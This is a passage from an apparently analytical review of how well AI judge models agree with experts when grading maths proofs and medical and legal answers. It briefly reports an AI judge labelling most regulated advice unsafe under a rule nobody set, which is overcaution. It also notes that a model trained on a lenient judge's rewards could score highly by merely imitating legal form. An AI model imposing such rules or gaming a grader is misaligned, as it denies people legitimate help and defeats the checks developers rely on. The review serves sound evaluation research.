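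Six models answered every question, and three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. They then gave five of the models pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. Each judge worked under three conditions: without a reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table gives kappa with the analysts for the two strongest judges, separating the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong:

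| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

With its own answers as references, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.64 over all the questions but only 0.14 on those where it was wrong, which are likely to be where a developer most needs a reliable label. A human reference removed most of the difference between the two values.

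The most important quality of a reference answer is correctness. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, a difference that was not significant. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one. The check is still necessary, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers in their MT-Bench sample, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent.

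The analysts could see the human reference while they labelled, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from using the same source, and a mistake in the reference could have misled both. The paper also claims that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong one with its own answers. This holds for single responses, where Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own, but not for pairs, where GPT-4o led by 0.64 to 0.56.

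### Stronger solvers and harder problems

A judge's error rates also depend on the model it is judging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, including GPT-4o and models as small as 2 billion parameters, attempt 2,347 mathematics problems with known answers 64 times each. The same models then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 without seeing the known answers. The sample included four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem where possible.

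The rise in one judge's false positive rate that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this experiment. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J would be only 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. Zhou and colleagues read examples to find out why, and found that weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

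Errors in the answer key or the matching program could explain part of the fall, but are unlikely to explain most of it. When a solver rarely makes mistakes, a larger share of the solutions marked wrong will actually be correct. But if the judge still caught 68% of the truly wrong solutions and accepted all the mislabelled ones, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" solutions would have to be correct to bring the figure down to 17%. The researchers had also used a second model to reduce these errors.

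Problem difficulty mostly affects how often judges reject correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhou and colleagues' judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct solution. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake. The share of wrong solutions that judges rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

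A judge that accepted 51% of correct solutions and 83% of incorrect ones would have a J of −0.32, so its labels would be worse than none. The two acceptance rates come from different sets of responses, though, and judges were better at recognising correct solutions when a strong model had written them. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of 0.30), and using a more capable judge hardly improved it.

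The judges in this experiment are old, and newer ones can solve many more of the problems, but solvers have improved too. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect of solver strength when they tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The judge's ability probably matters only relative to the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the solver.

### How judges compare with expert graders

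Studies of proof grading use different scales, which changes what counts as agreement. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of recent olympiad problems with solutions by leading models, labels each step separately and counts a step as wrong if it follows from an earlier mistake. If step 3 of 10 is wrong and all the later steps depend on it, eight steps are labeled wrong. A judge that marks only step 3 has found the error but disagrees with the other seven labels. Olympiad graders instead score the whole proof from 0 to 7, usually following a marking scheme that states how many points each part is worth.

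Four studies compare AI judges with experts on whole proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs by six models. The thirteen graders who labelled them had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection. Naik and colleagues tested six judges on three existing sets of competition proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Grayzel used one of those sets, IMO-GradingBench. It comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and has 1,000 proofs with expert scores. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to grade.

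| | Dekoninck and colleagues | Naik and colleagues | Grayzel | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Correct or incorrect | Correct (7 points) or incorrect | Pass (6 or 7 points) or fail | 0 to 7 |
| Help for the judge | None in the main test | None | Reference proof | Reference proof and marking scheme, or none |
| Agreement between experts | 90.4% | – | – | Weighted kappa 0.76 |
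| Best result by a judge | GPT-5: 89.3% agreement | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 87.7% balanced accuracy | Three small models, all passing: 87.9% agreement | Weighted kappa below 0.70 with help, at most 0.53 without |
| Direction of errors | – | Small models pass too many flawed proofs | Two of the three small models pass too many | Three of four judges score too high |

GPT-5 judged proofs with 89.3% accuracy, close to the experts' 90.4%, and with only 292 proofs the difference could easily be chance. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Models also tended to do worse at judging their own proofs. o3 scored 76.9% on its own proofs, lower than it scored on any other model's.

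Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how often a single expert errs by solving

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

where p is the chance that one grader gives the wrong label. The two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, and p comes out at about 5%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. A well-hidden error that gets past one grader will often get past the other, so the true rate is probably higher.

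Naik and colleagues' best judge had a J of 0.75, and their worst, Qwen3.5-35B, had a J of 0.53. The difference came almost entirely from how the judges handled flawed proofs. Small models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt that required strict step-by-step checking made judges reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Small models could find most errors with the right instructions. Using 12 prompts produced by an automated search, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the errors in 137 of 140 flawed proofs when the results were taken together. With the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108, and with some prompts it rejected more than a third of the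 correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a panel that calls the same judge 12 times, using 8 different prompts, and passes a proof only if at least 8 calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Grayzel combined three small open models instead. The paper reports precision and recall on all 1,000 proofs, of which experts passed 34.1%, so it is possible to work out the false positive rate and J:

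| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Share of passes that experts had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 9.5% | 0.72 | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 18.2% | 0.71 | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 27.7% | 0.68 | 36.0% |
| Majority of the three | 91.2% | 16.2% | 0.75 | 25.6% |
| All three must pass | 77.7% | 6.8% | 0.71 | 14.5% |

Requiring all three to pass gave the highest raw agreement, but the majority vote had the highest J. The stricter rule makes more sense where a false pass is a serious problem, although experts failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. Grayzel had expected this rule to give the best agreement on the 600 proofs set aside for testing, but it only tied with the other combinations.

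Larger models did no better than GPT-OSS-120B at pass-or-fail grading on a sample of 200 proofs. Kappa was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these differences are within the margin of error. GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.0016 per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 about $0.16. The larger models' rankings of the proofs matched the experts' scores more closely, so these models may be worth the price when a developer needs more than pass or fail.

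Partial credit is where judges fall furthest short. Ospanov and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

κ(weighted) = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ · Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ · Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here i and j are the two scores, O is how often each combination occurs and E is how often it would occur by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.76. Every judge's kappa was below 0.70, even with a reference proof and marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave 1.35 points too many on average. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 48 solutions to six problems, but every judge's kappa was lower than the experts'.

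### Does a reference proof close the gap?

Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference made a large difference for questions with a definite answer. The evidence on proofs is mixed. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%. Some weaker judges gained up to 4.7 points, but none of the changes was significant. Ospanov and colleagues found that providing both a reference proof and a marking scheme raised weighted kappa by only 0.06 on average. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with them because they often failed to follow the reference proof and made up claims about it.

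A reference answer gives the judge enough to go on, because a response with a different final answer is wrong. A reference proof shows one valid route, but the response may take another, and the judge still has to find any false step itself. Even the modest gain that Ospanov and colleagues found may be optimistic. They made their flawed solutions by editing the reference proofs, so a judge could have found many of the errors by comparing the two texts line by line. A model's own proof would usually differ much more from the reference.

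References may still help small judges catch up with frontier models. Without a reference, Naik and colleagues' small models were up to about 10 points behind, while Grayzel's best small models kept up when all the judges had one. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out. The two studies used different judges and pass marks, so comparing them doesn't prove that references made the difference.

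How the judge reaches its score also matters. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair each defence was, returning most often to the scores that looked most promising. After 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods tied at 0.66. The method can't be used on a new theorem because every defence refers to the reference proof.

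### When the experts are wrong

Experts also make mistakes when writing problems and answer keys. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with short final answers, which a program checks against a key. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

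The 42% can include errors in the wording of problems, so the share with wrong answers may be smaller. But if even a quarter of the faulty problems had a wrong answer in the key, correct responses to about 10% of all problems would be marked wrong, and a perfect solver could score no more than about 90%. Reinforcement learning on problems with wrong keys would reward the model for repeating the expert's mistake.

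Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. A few errors make little difference when the best models solve 5% of the problems, but they may account for many of the remaining failures once models solve nearly all of them. The benchmark's owner can look for such errors by having experts recheck every problem on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

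### When output outruns expert checking

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

Experts would take a long time to check this much new mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 graders checked more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks, but those were for competition problems, often with an official solution to consult. A research manuscript has no official solution, and only a few specialists may be able to follow it. Having two specialists spend a week each on all 722 manuscripts, one manuscript at a time, would take about 28 person-years.

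When a Lean proof exists, an expert mainly has to check the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. This is a recent development. In 2025, the best formal model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary-language proofs for almost 83% of the subset they tested.

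For the other manuscripts, an AI judge could help experts decide which to read first. Suppose 10 of 100 manuscripts contain a serious error, and the judge correctly classifies 88% of the flawed ones and 88% of the sound ones, like the best judge in Naik and colleagues' study. It would flag about 9 flawed manuscripts and 11 sound ones. Experts could then find most of the errors by reading the 20 or so flagged manuscripts instead of all 100, and fewer than 2% of those the judge didn't flag would be flawed.

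But a model that can write research papers may make mistakes that are much harder to find. If the judge caught only 17% of the flawed manuscripts, as Qwen2.5-72B did with wrong solutions by a stronger solver, it would flag about 2 of the 10 flawed manuscripts. Of the manuscripts that passed, 9.5% would be flawed, barely below the 10% before checking. Experts would have to read some of the manuscripts that the judge had passed to tell which of these situations applied.

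An AI judge may be more useful for assisting experts than for replacing them. After the first few hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues gave their graders a list of possible faults in each proof, written by o4-mini without a verdict. The graders reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, so there was no sign that they were simply adopting those verdicts.

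### Where a judge is informative now

For problems with a short final answer, an AI judge's verdict is informative if the judge has a correct answer key. The AI grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* graded 98.9% of short answers correctly. Without a key, a judge's verdict is informative mainly on problems the judge can solve itself, and much less informative when a stronger model wrote the solution.

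In Naik and colleagues' and Grayzel's studies, the better judges have a J of about 0.7 to 0.75 on whether an ordinary-language proof of a competition problem is correct. That is high enough to compare models of clearly different ability or to choose proofs for an expert to read, but too low to certify any single proof. Judges are less reliable on partial credit. None of these studies measured J for research-level proofs, so a developer should not assume that it is positive for them. Models stronger than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have appeared since the tests and may judge better, but they also write more convincing proofs.

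When a proof is formalised in Lean, Lean checks the steps, so an AI judge's assessment of them adds nothing. An expert still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

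## Medical and legal questions

Once a proof is in Lean, a mathematician only has to check what it proves. Medicine and law have few programs that can take over that much of an expert's work. The right answer also depends on changing guidelines, statutes and court decisions, and on the circumstances of the person asking. Labels from doctors and lawyers are expensive, so researchers have tested how closely judge models can reproduce them.

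### What a licensed professional adds

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, states the usual dose and tells her to take it with food. A lay rater could look up the dose and the food advice and find both correct. A pharmacist would reject the response, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin.

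The pharmacist knows the current standard of care and notices what the response leaves out. Omissions are hard for other people to catch because nothing in the response points to them. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. The lawyers said they compare the answer's statements with the contract and then look for omissions. One searches the whole contract for keywords from the question, and another checks that if a clause has five exceptions, the answer lists all five.

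The pharmacist is also responsible for her advice and can lose her licence over it, which is not true of even an accurate judge model.

People who say that AI cannot replace a doctor or a lawyer may mean that the model's verdicts are wrong too often, or that the law or a profession requires a person to answer for the decision. Experiments can test the first claim, and a better model could make it false, but the second doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a rule of the second kind when it labelled most regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

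Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, shows that being accurate is separate from being responsible for a decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the Chamber's entrance examination. Members must be Polish citizens with a law degree, a professional legal qualification, at least five years' experience and a clean criminal record, so even a model with full marks could not join. A member who signed a model's decisions without reading them would be responsible for them but would not make them more accurate.

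For most labelling, accuracy matters more than responsibility, because a benchmark score does not decide a patient's treatment or a legal case. Responsibility becomes important when the label decides whether an answer is used, for example when a law firm sends an answer to a client because a judge model approved it.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users in 2024

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is one of the earlier studies to compare an LLM judge with experts. Its judge, GPT-4, is now several generations old, but few later studies have compared experts, lay users and a judge on the same questions.

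The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field and gave their reasons. GPT-4 did the same, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert. For each pair, the experts and the judge also answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate. The table gives the judge's agreement with the experts:

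| Which answer is better on | Dietetics, ordinary prompt | Dietetics, expert prompt | Mental health, ordinary prompt | Mental health, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |

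With the expert prompt, the AI judge agreed with experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health; these often-quoted figures are overall results. Experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the judge's margin over chance was about two thirds of the experts'.

The judge did best on professional standards in dietetics and accuracy in mental health, both at 80%. Its worst result was for clarity in mental health with the expert prompt, which fell from 70% to 40%. Each narrow question covered only about ten pairs per field, so that fall amounts to about three pairs.

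The written reasons suggest why GPT-4 and the experts disagreed. GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, but one psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts also objected to misleading, outdated or incomplete advice, problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. For example, one answer failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes.

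Szymanski and colleagues then asked ten lay users per field which answers were better overall. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields with the ordinary prompt, and 76% with the expert prompt. The researchers suggest that models learn to judge as lay users do because developers train them largely on lay preferences. If so, a developer who checked an AI judge on medical questions against lay labels would find high agreement and miss the problem.

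The evidence that the judge agrees more with lay users than with experts is weaker than the paper's p-value of less than 0.0001 implies. All eight overall percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers reduced each group's votes to one verdict per question. If so, the judge agreed with lay users on 20 of 25 questions in each field, and with experts on 16 in dietetics and 15 in mental health, a difference of only four or five questions.

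### Judges and physicians on the same criteria

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, replaces the open question of which response is better with a list of criteria. For each criterion, a judge model decides whether the response meets it. The usual measure of agreement with physicians is macro-F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight:

macro-F1 = [F1(met) + F1(not met)] / 2

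A coin toss scores about 0.5 if both verdicts are equally common.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, also checked the judges on 52 of the original English cases. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another, so the judges' margin over a coin toss was about three quarters of the physicians'. On the Japanese cases, two physicians who labelled the same 911 items agreed on only 75.6% of them (kappa 0.51), even though the criteria were yes-or-no.

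The human ceiling also depends on what researchers compare. The two Japanese physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels that settled their disagreements. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would appear to beat the physicians' 0.756, even though both physicians scored higher against those same labels. That test favors the physicians, because the final labels derive partly from their own. A fairer test would score the judge and each physician against labels from other physicians.

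*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, made a much larger comparison, with 82,500 matched decisions from each of two groups of physicians. Its judge reached an average macro-F1 of 0.826. In the first group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still training in their specialty. All 45 physicians in the second group were more senior. Physician labels can therefore reflect quite different levels of expertise.

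Some measures of agreement make a judge look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A coin toss could get almost the same results. Suppose three doctors give yes-or-no labels and split on 60% of the items. A coin toss will match at least one doctor on every split item and on half of the others, which is 80% of all items, but it will match the majority on only 50%.

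*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which generates reports on rare diseases, counts a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores are no more than two points apart. Two people choosing scores at random would meet that standard 44% of the time on a ten-point scale and 76% of the time on a five-point scale. The study also reports weighted kappa, but from only 30 assessments.

AI judges did less well when a patient's question lacked important information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items. Agreement with the stricter clinician (kappa) was 0.26 for GPT-5.5 and 0.55 for Grok. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than that clinician on 17 items. Leniency is the more dangerous error because it would include approving the advice about ibuprofen.

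Combining the four judges helped only when the researchers required all of them to approve an item. That rule gave a kappa of 0.56 and was too lenient on about 8 items, compared with 16 when two approvals were enough, but Grok alone did about as well. The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.04 to 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and 0.30 to 0.77 for Grok, so even the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from several medical specialties, cites two more results unfavourable to AI judges. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. A panel of judges was only slightly better. Shi and colleagues collected ratings of real cases from more than 400 physicians and found that the physicians' ratings differed substantially from the AI judges' ratings.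 *AI Consilium* concludes that researchers should validate a judge separately for each criterion, by the same logic as measuring J separately for each query class.

### Why narrow questions work better

*AI Consilium* contrasts these results with those of Croxford and colleagues, who found high agreement between AI judges and people on summaries of clinical records. Summaries are easier to judge because a judge given the record can check them against it, without having to determine which treatment the patient should receive.

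Judges also do well at extracting facts. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 listed the diagnoses in a response, found a particular diagnosis's position in the list and decided whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. An experienced clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 on every task. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with eight trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. Agreement was lowest, at 91.1%, on whether Chinese responses had used the available context properly. Neither study shows how closely two clinicians would agree on the same items, since the first used one clinician and the second used annotators it doesn't describe as physicians.

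The question "Which response is better?" is hard because the rater has to decide which qualities matter, assess each response on them, and decide how much each one counts. Suppose one response gives a patient with diabetes two useful changes to make, while another provides a full week of meals but doesn't mention low blood sugar. Two dietitians could agree on these facts and still prefer different responses. If they were asked only whether a response warns about low blood sugar, they would have just one fact to check.

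A validated instrument is a set of such questions for which researchers have shown that trained people reach similar scores and that the scores reflect the intended quality. Its definitions also leave a judge model less room to substitute its own preferences, such as GPT-4's preference for detail.

Structure doesn't guarantee close agreement. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and an AI judge used the same rubrics to score model-written notes for patients' first visits. On one of the two datasets, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the judge's scores were consistently too high.

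The results for narrow questions also come mostly from newer judges, so the improvement since 2024 isn't due to the questions alone. Narrow questions are easier for people too, so they raise both the human ceiling and the judge's score.

Assessing whether a response is complete requires knowing what a good response would contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which a judge agreed with people 89% of the time on whether answers to medical questions had missing content. That agreement may mean little if most of the answers were complete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* calls it an open question whether judges can match skilled clinicians on completeness. A judge can easily check an answer about warfarin against a criterion such as "warns about bleeding", but someone who knows about the drug has to write that criterion first.

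### When a judge passes what the examiners fail

The most striking disagreement between an AI judge and legal experts comes from the Polish examination. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment based on the facts of a dispute. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, write judgments using a searchable collection of laws and earlier rulings. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

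| Committee's score / GPT-4o's score | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions, of 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of facts, of 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style, of 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total, of 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o passed all three judgments that the committee failed. It overrated the worst one most, by 77 points, compared with 51 for the best. It ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's, while the committee did the opposite. On language and style, GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed about two of the three judgments.

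GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 points for legal provisions, and the committee gave every one zero. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and of rulings that had little to do with the case. GPT-4.1 had also invented a legal problem that was not in the facts. Its judgment was so well presented that at first it looked legally sound even to the committee. The committee found the errors by following the argument, whereas GPT-4o's written feedback dealt mostly with surface features.

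A model trained with this judge's scores as rewards could earn nearly full marks by writing something that looked like a legal judgment, so the training would give it little incentive to apply the law correctly.

Three texts are too few to estimate a general error rate. None of them was acceptable, so they can't show how GPT-4o would have scored a good one, and J can't be calculated. The study used only one committee, so it provides no human ceiling, although a second committee probably wouldn't differ by 50 points or more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might detect a citation of a law that doesn't exist.

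Models did much better at finding specific facts. Karp and colleagues had models extract procedural details from 101 cases, including when the appellant filed the appeal and how large a fee it paid. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no details and 98.1% on the others. This suggests that an AI judge could reliably check whether a judgment states such facts correctly, although GPT-4.1 wasn't grading another model's work.

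### Splitting a legal answer into points

Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal software company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, designed a judge to imitate the way lawyers review an answer. It divides an answer about a contract into separate statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points that are missing. Four formulas turn the labels into scores:

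correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

relevance = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms makes two correct statements and one irrelevant one, and leaves out one point. Its correctness is 2/2 = 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so its relevance is also 2/3.

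The judge, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the contract but no reference answer. On public contracts from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, its correctness score on a five-point scale matched the lawyers' score 88% of the time, while two lawyers matched each other 77% of the time. For relevance, the judge matched the lawyers' score 35% of the time, compared with 53% for two lawyers.

Both results are less clear than they look. The researchers had deliberately made 20 of the 170 LegalBench answers wrong or partly wrong, and most of the others were fully correct. A judge that gave every answer full marks for correctness would therefore also have matched the lawyers on up to 88% of the answers. The actual judge's correctness scores were still informative, with a correlation of 0.70 with the lawyers' scores. On the company's own contracts, which had no planted errors, the correlation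 was only 0.26. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

Rounding may have made the AI judge look worse on relevance. The researchers rounded its scores down to the nearest quarter, so a 0.95 became 0.75 and didn't match a lawyer's score of 1. But the correlation between its scores and the lawyers' scores, which doesn't depend on the rounding, was also low, at 0.35 on the public contracts and 0.37 on the company's own.

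Two lawyers' agreement on correctness also rose, from 77% to 88%, when they labelled the separate statements instead of scoring the whole answer. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. Since the same lawyers reviewed the same answers, this supports the explanation for why narrow questions work better. There is much less room for disagreement in checking a statement against a contract than in deciding what a client needs to know.

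The company proposes letting the judge approve answers that score 1 on correctness and at least 0.80 or 0.85 on relevance, so that lawyers read only the rest. It estimates that this would save up to 50% of review time on its own contracts and 30% on the public ones. Lawyers would still need to read a sample of the approved answers to find out how many contain errors. A firm may also remain responsible for an answer that none of its lawyers has read.

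### Legal searches and human-rights cases

Legal research tools find documents before they write an answer, so someone has to judge whether each document is relevant. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) compared six AI judges with people who had rated the relevance of passages from 1 to 4. The best judge, GPT-4o, gave the same score as the human raters 56% of the time. Its agreement with them was 0.35 by kappa but 0.78 by Gwet's AC2.

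Part of the difference comes from how the two measures treat near misses. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 instead of a 4 as a complete disagreement, while this version of AC2 gives it 8/9 of full credit. A low kappa and a high AC2 suggest that GPT-4o was often slightly wrong but rarely far off. The comparison includes no second human rater, so it cannot show whether people would do better than 56%.

Like Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Pradhan and colleagues warn that Krippendorff's alpha can be misleadingly low on skewed data. They recommend AC2 instead. AC2 has the opposite weakness. Its simplest form, AC1, estimates chance agreement between two raters on a yes-or-no question as

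pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items to which the two raters give one of the labels. AC1 is about 0.95 for the always-"safe" judge in the earlier example and 0.86 for the judge that caught 30 of the 50 unsafe responses, so a developer who chose by AC1 would pick the useless one. A high AC2 on skewed data should therefore come with the error rates for each label.

LLaMA2-70B gave the same score as people only 26% of the time, the lowest of the six judges, but its rank correlation of 0.68 was the second highest. It could put passages in roughly the right order even though its scores were usually wrong. That would make it useful for sorting search results, but not for discarding every passage below a fixed score.

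Judging legal reasons seems harder than judging relevance. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) covers ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For each case, a legal expert and two computer programs selected passages to support that finding. A second expert then judged whether each of the 30 selections supported the finding and whether it was enough to reach it. Three open-weight judge models answered the same questions.

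Llama-3.1-70B had the highest agreement with the second expert, a kappa of 0.40 on whether a selection was sufficient. With only 30 documents, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the judge could be nearly useless or quite good. Its kappa on whether a selection supported the finding was 0.29, with an interval that included zero. Showing the judges examples of the expert's verdicts raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. Only one expert labelled these selections, so the judges' scores can't be compared with agreement between experts.

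Many of the selections should have been easy to reject, because the programs often produced fragments such as loose dates and phrases without a verb. The expert judged most of the selections neither supportive nor sufficient. The judges' low agreement is therefore a bad sign for cases where the reasons are well written but legally wrong.

The same study shows how legal knowledge can improve labels that look routine. An earlier dataset had listed 3,549 training cases as ones in which the court found no violation, but Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 belonged there. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation. A person who knows the court's procedure would see the difference, but a model trained on the old labels would learn to confuse inadmissible cases with findings of no violation.

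Experts can also prepare the material that an AI judge uses. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), legal experts helped write a 26-item checklist for summaries of court cases. Writing it took more than ten hours. The judge compares a model's summary with one written by a person, item by item. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with each other on these comparisons, with a kappa of 0.81 for the legal summaries and 0.87 for clinical notes, but these figures don't show whether a lawyer or doctor would agree with either model.

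### Which labels still need an expert

In medicine, AI judges provide useful labels when the answer is in a patient's record or when the criterion names a specific fact to look for. They are somewhat less reliable than physicians on HealthBench's criteria, but may be reliable enough to compare two models that differ clearly, if they make similar errors on both. In law, the evidence for using AI judges is strongest when the task is to extract procedural facts or check statements against a contract.

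Experts are still needed to decide whether a medical response omits something dangerous and whether a legal argument applies the right provisions. In small studies, AI judges have been too lenient on both. A developer can reduce the expert's work by having an AI judge extract the claims and citations first, so that the expert has time to look for omissions and follow the argument.

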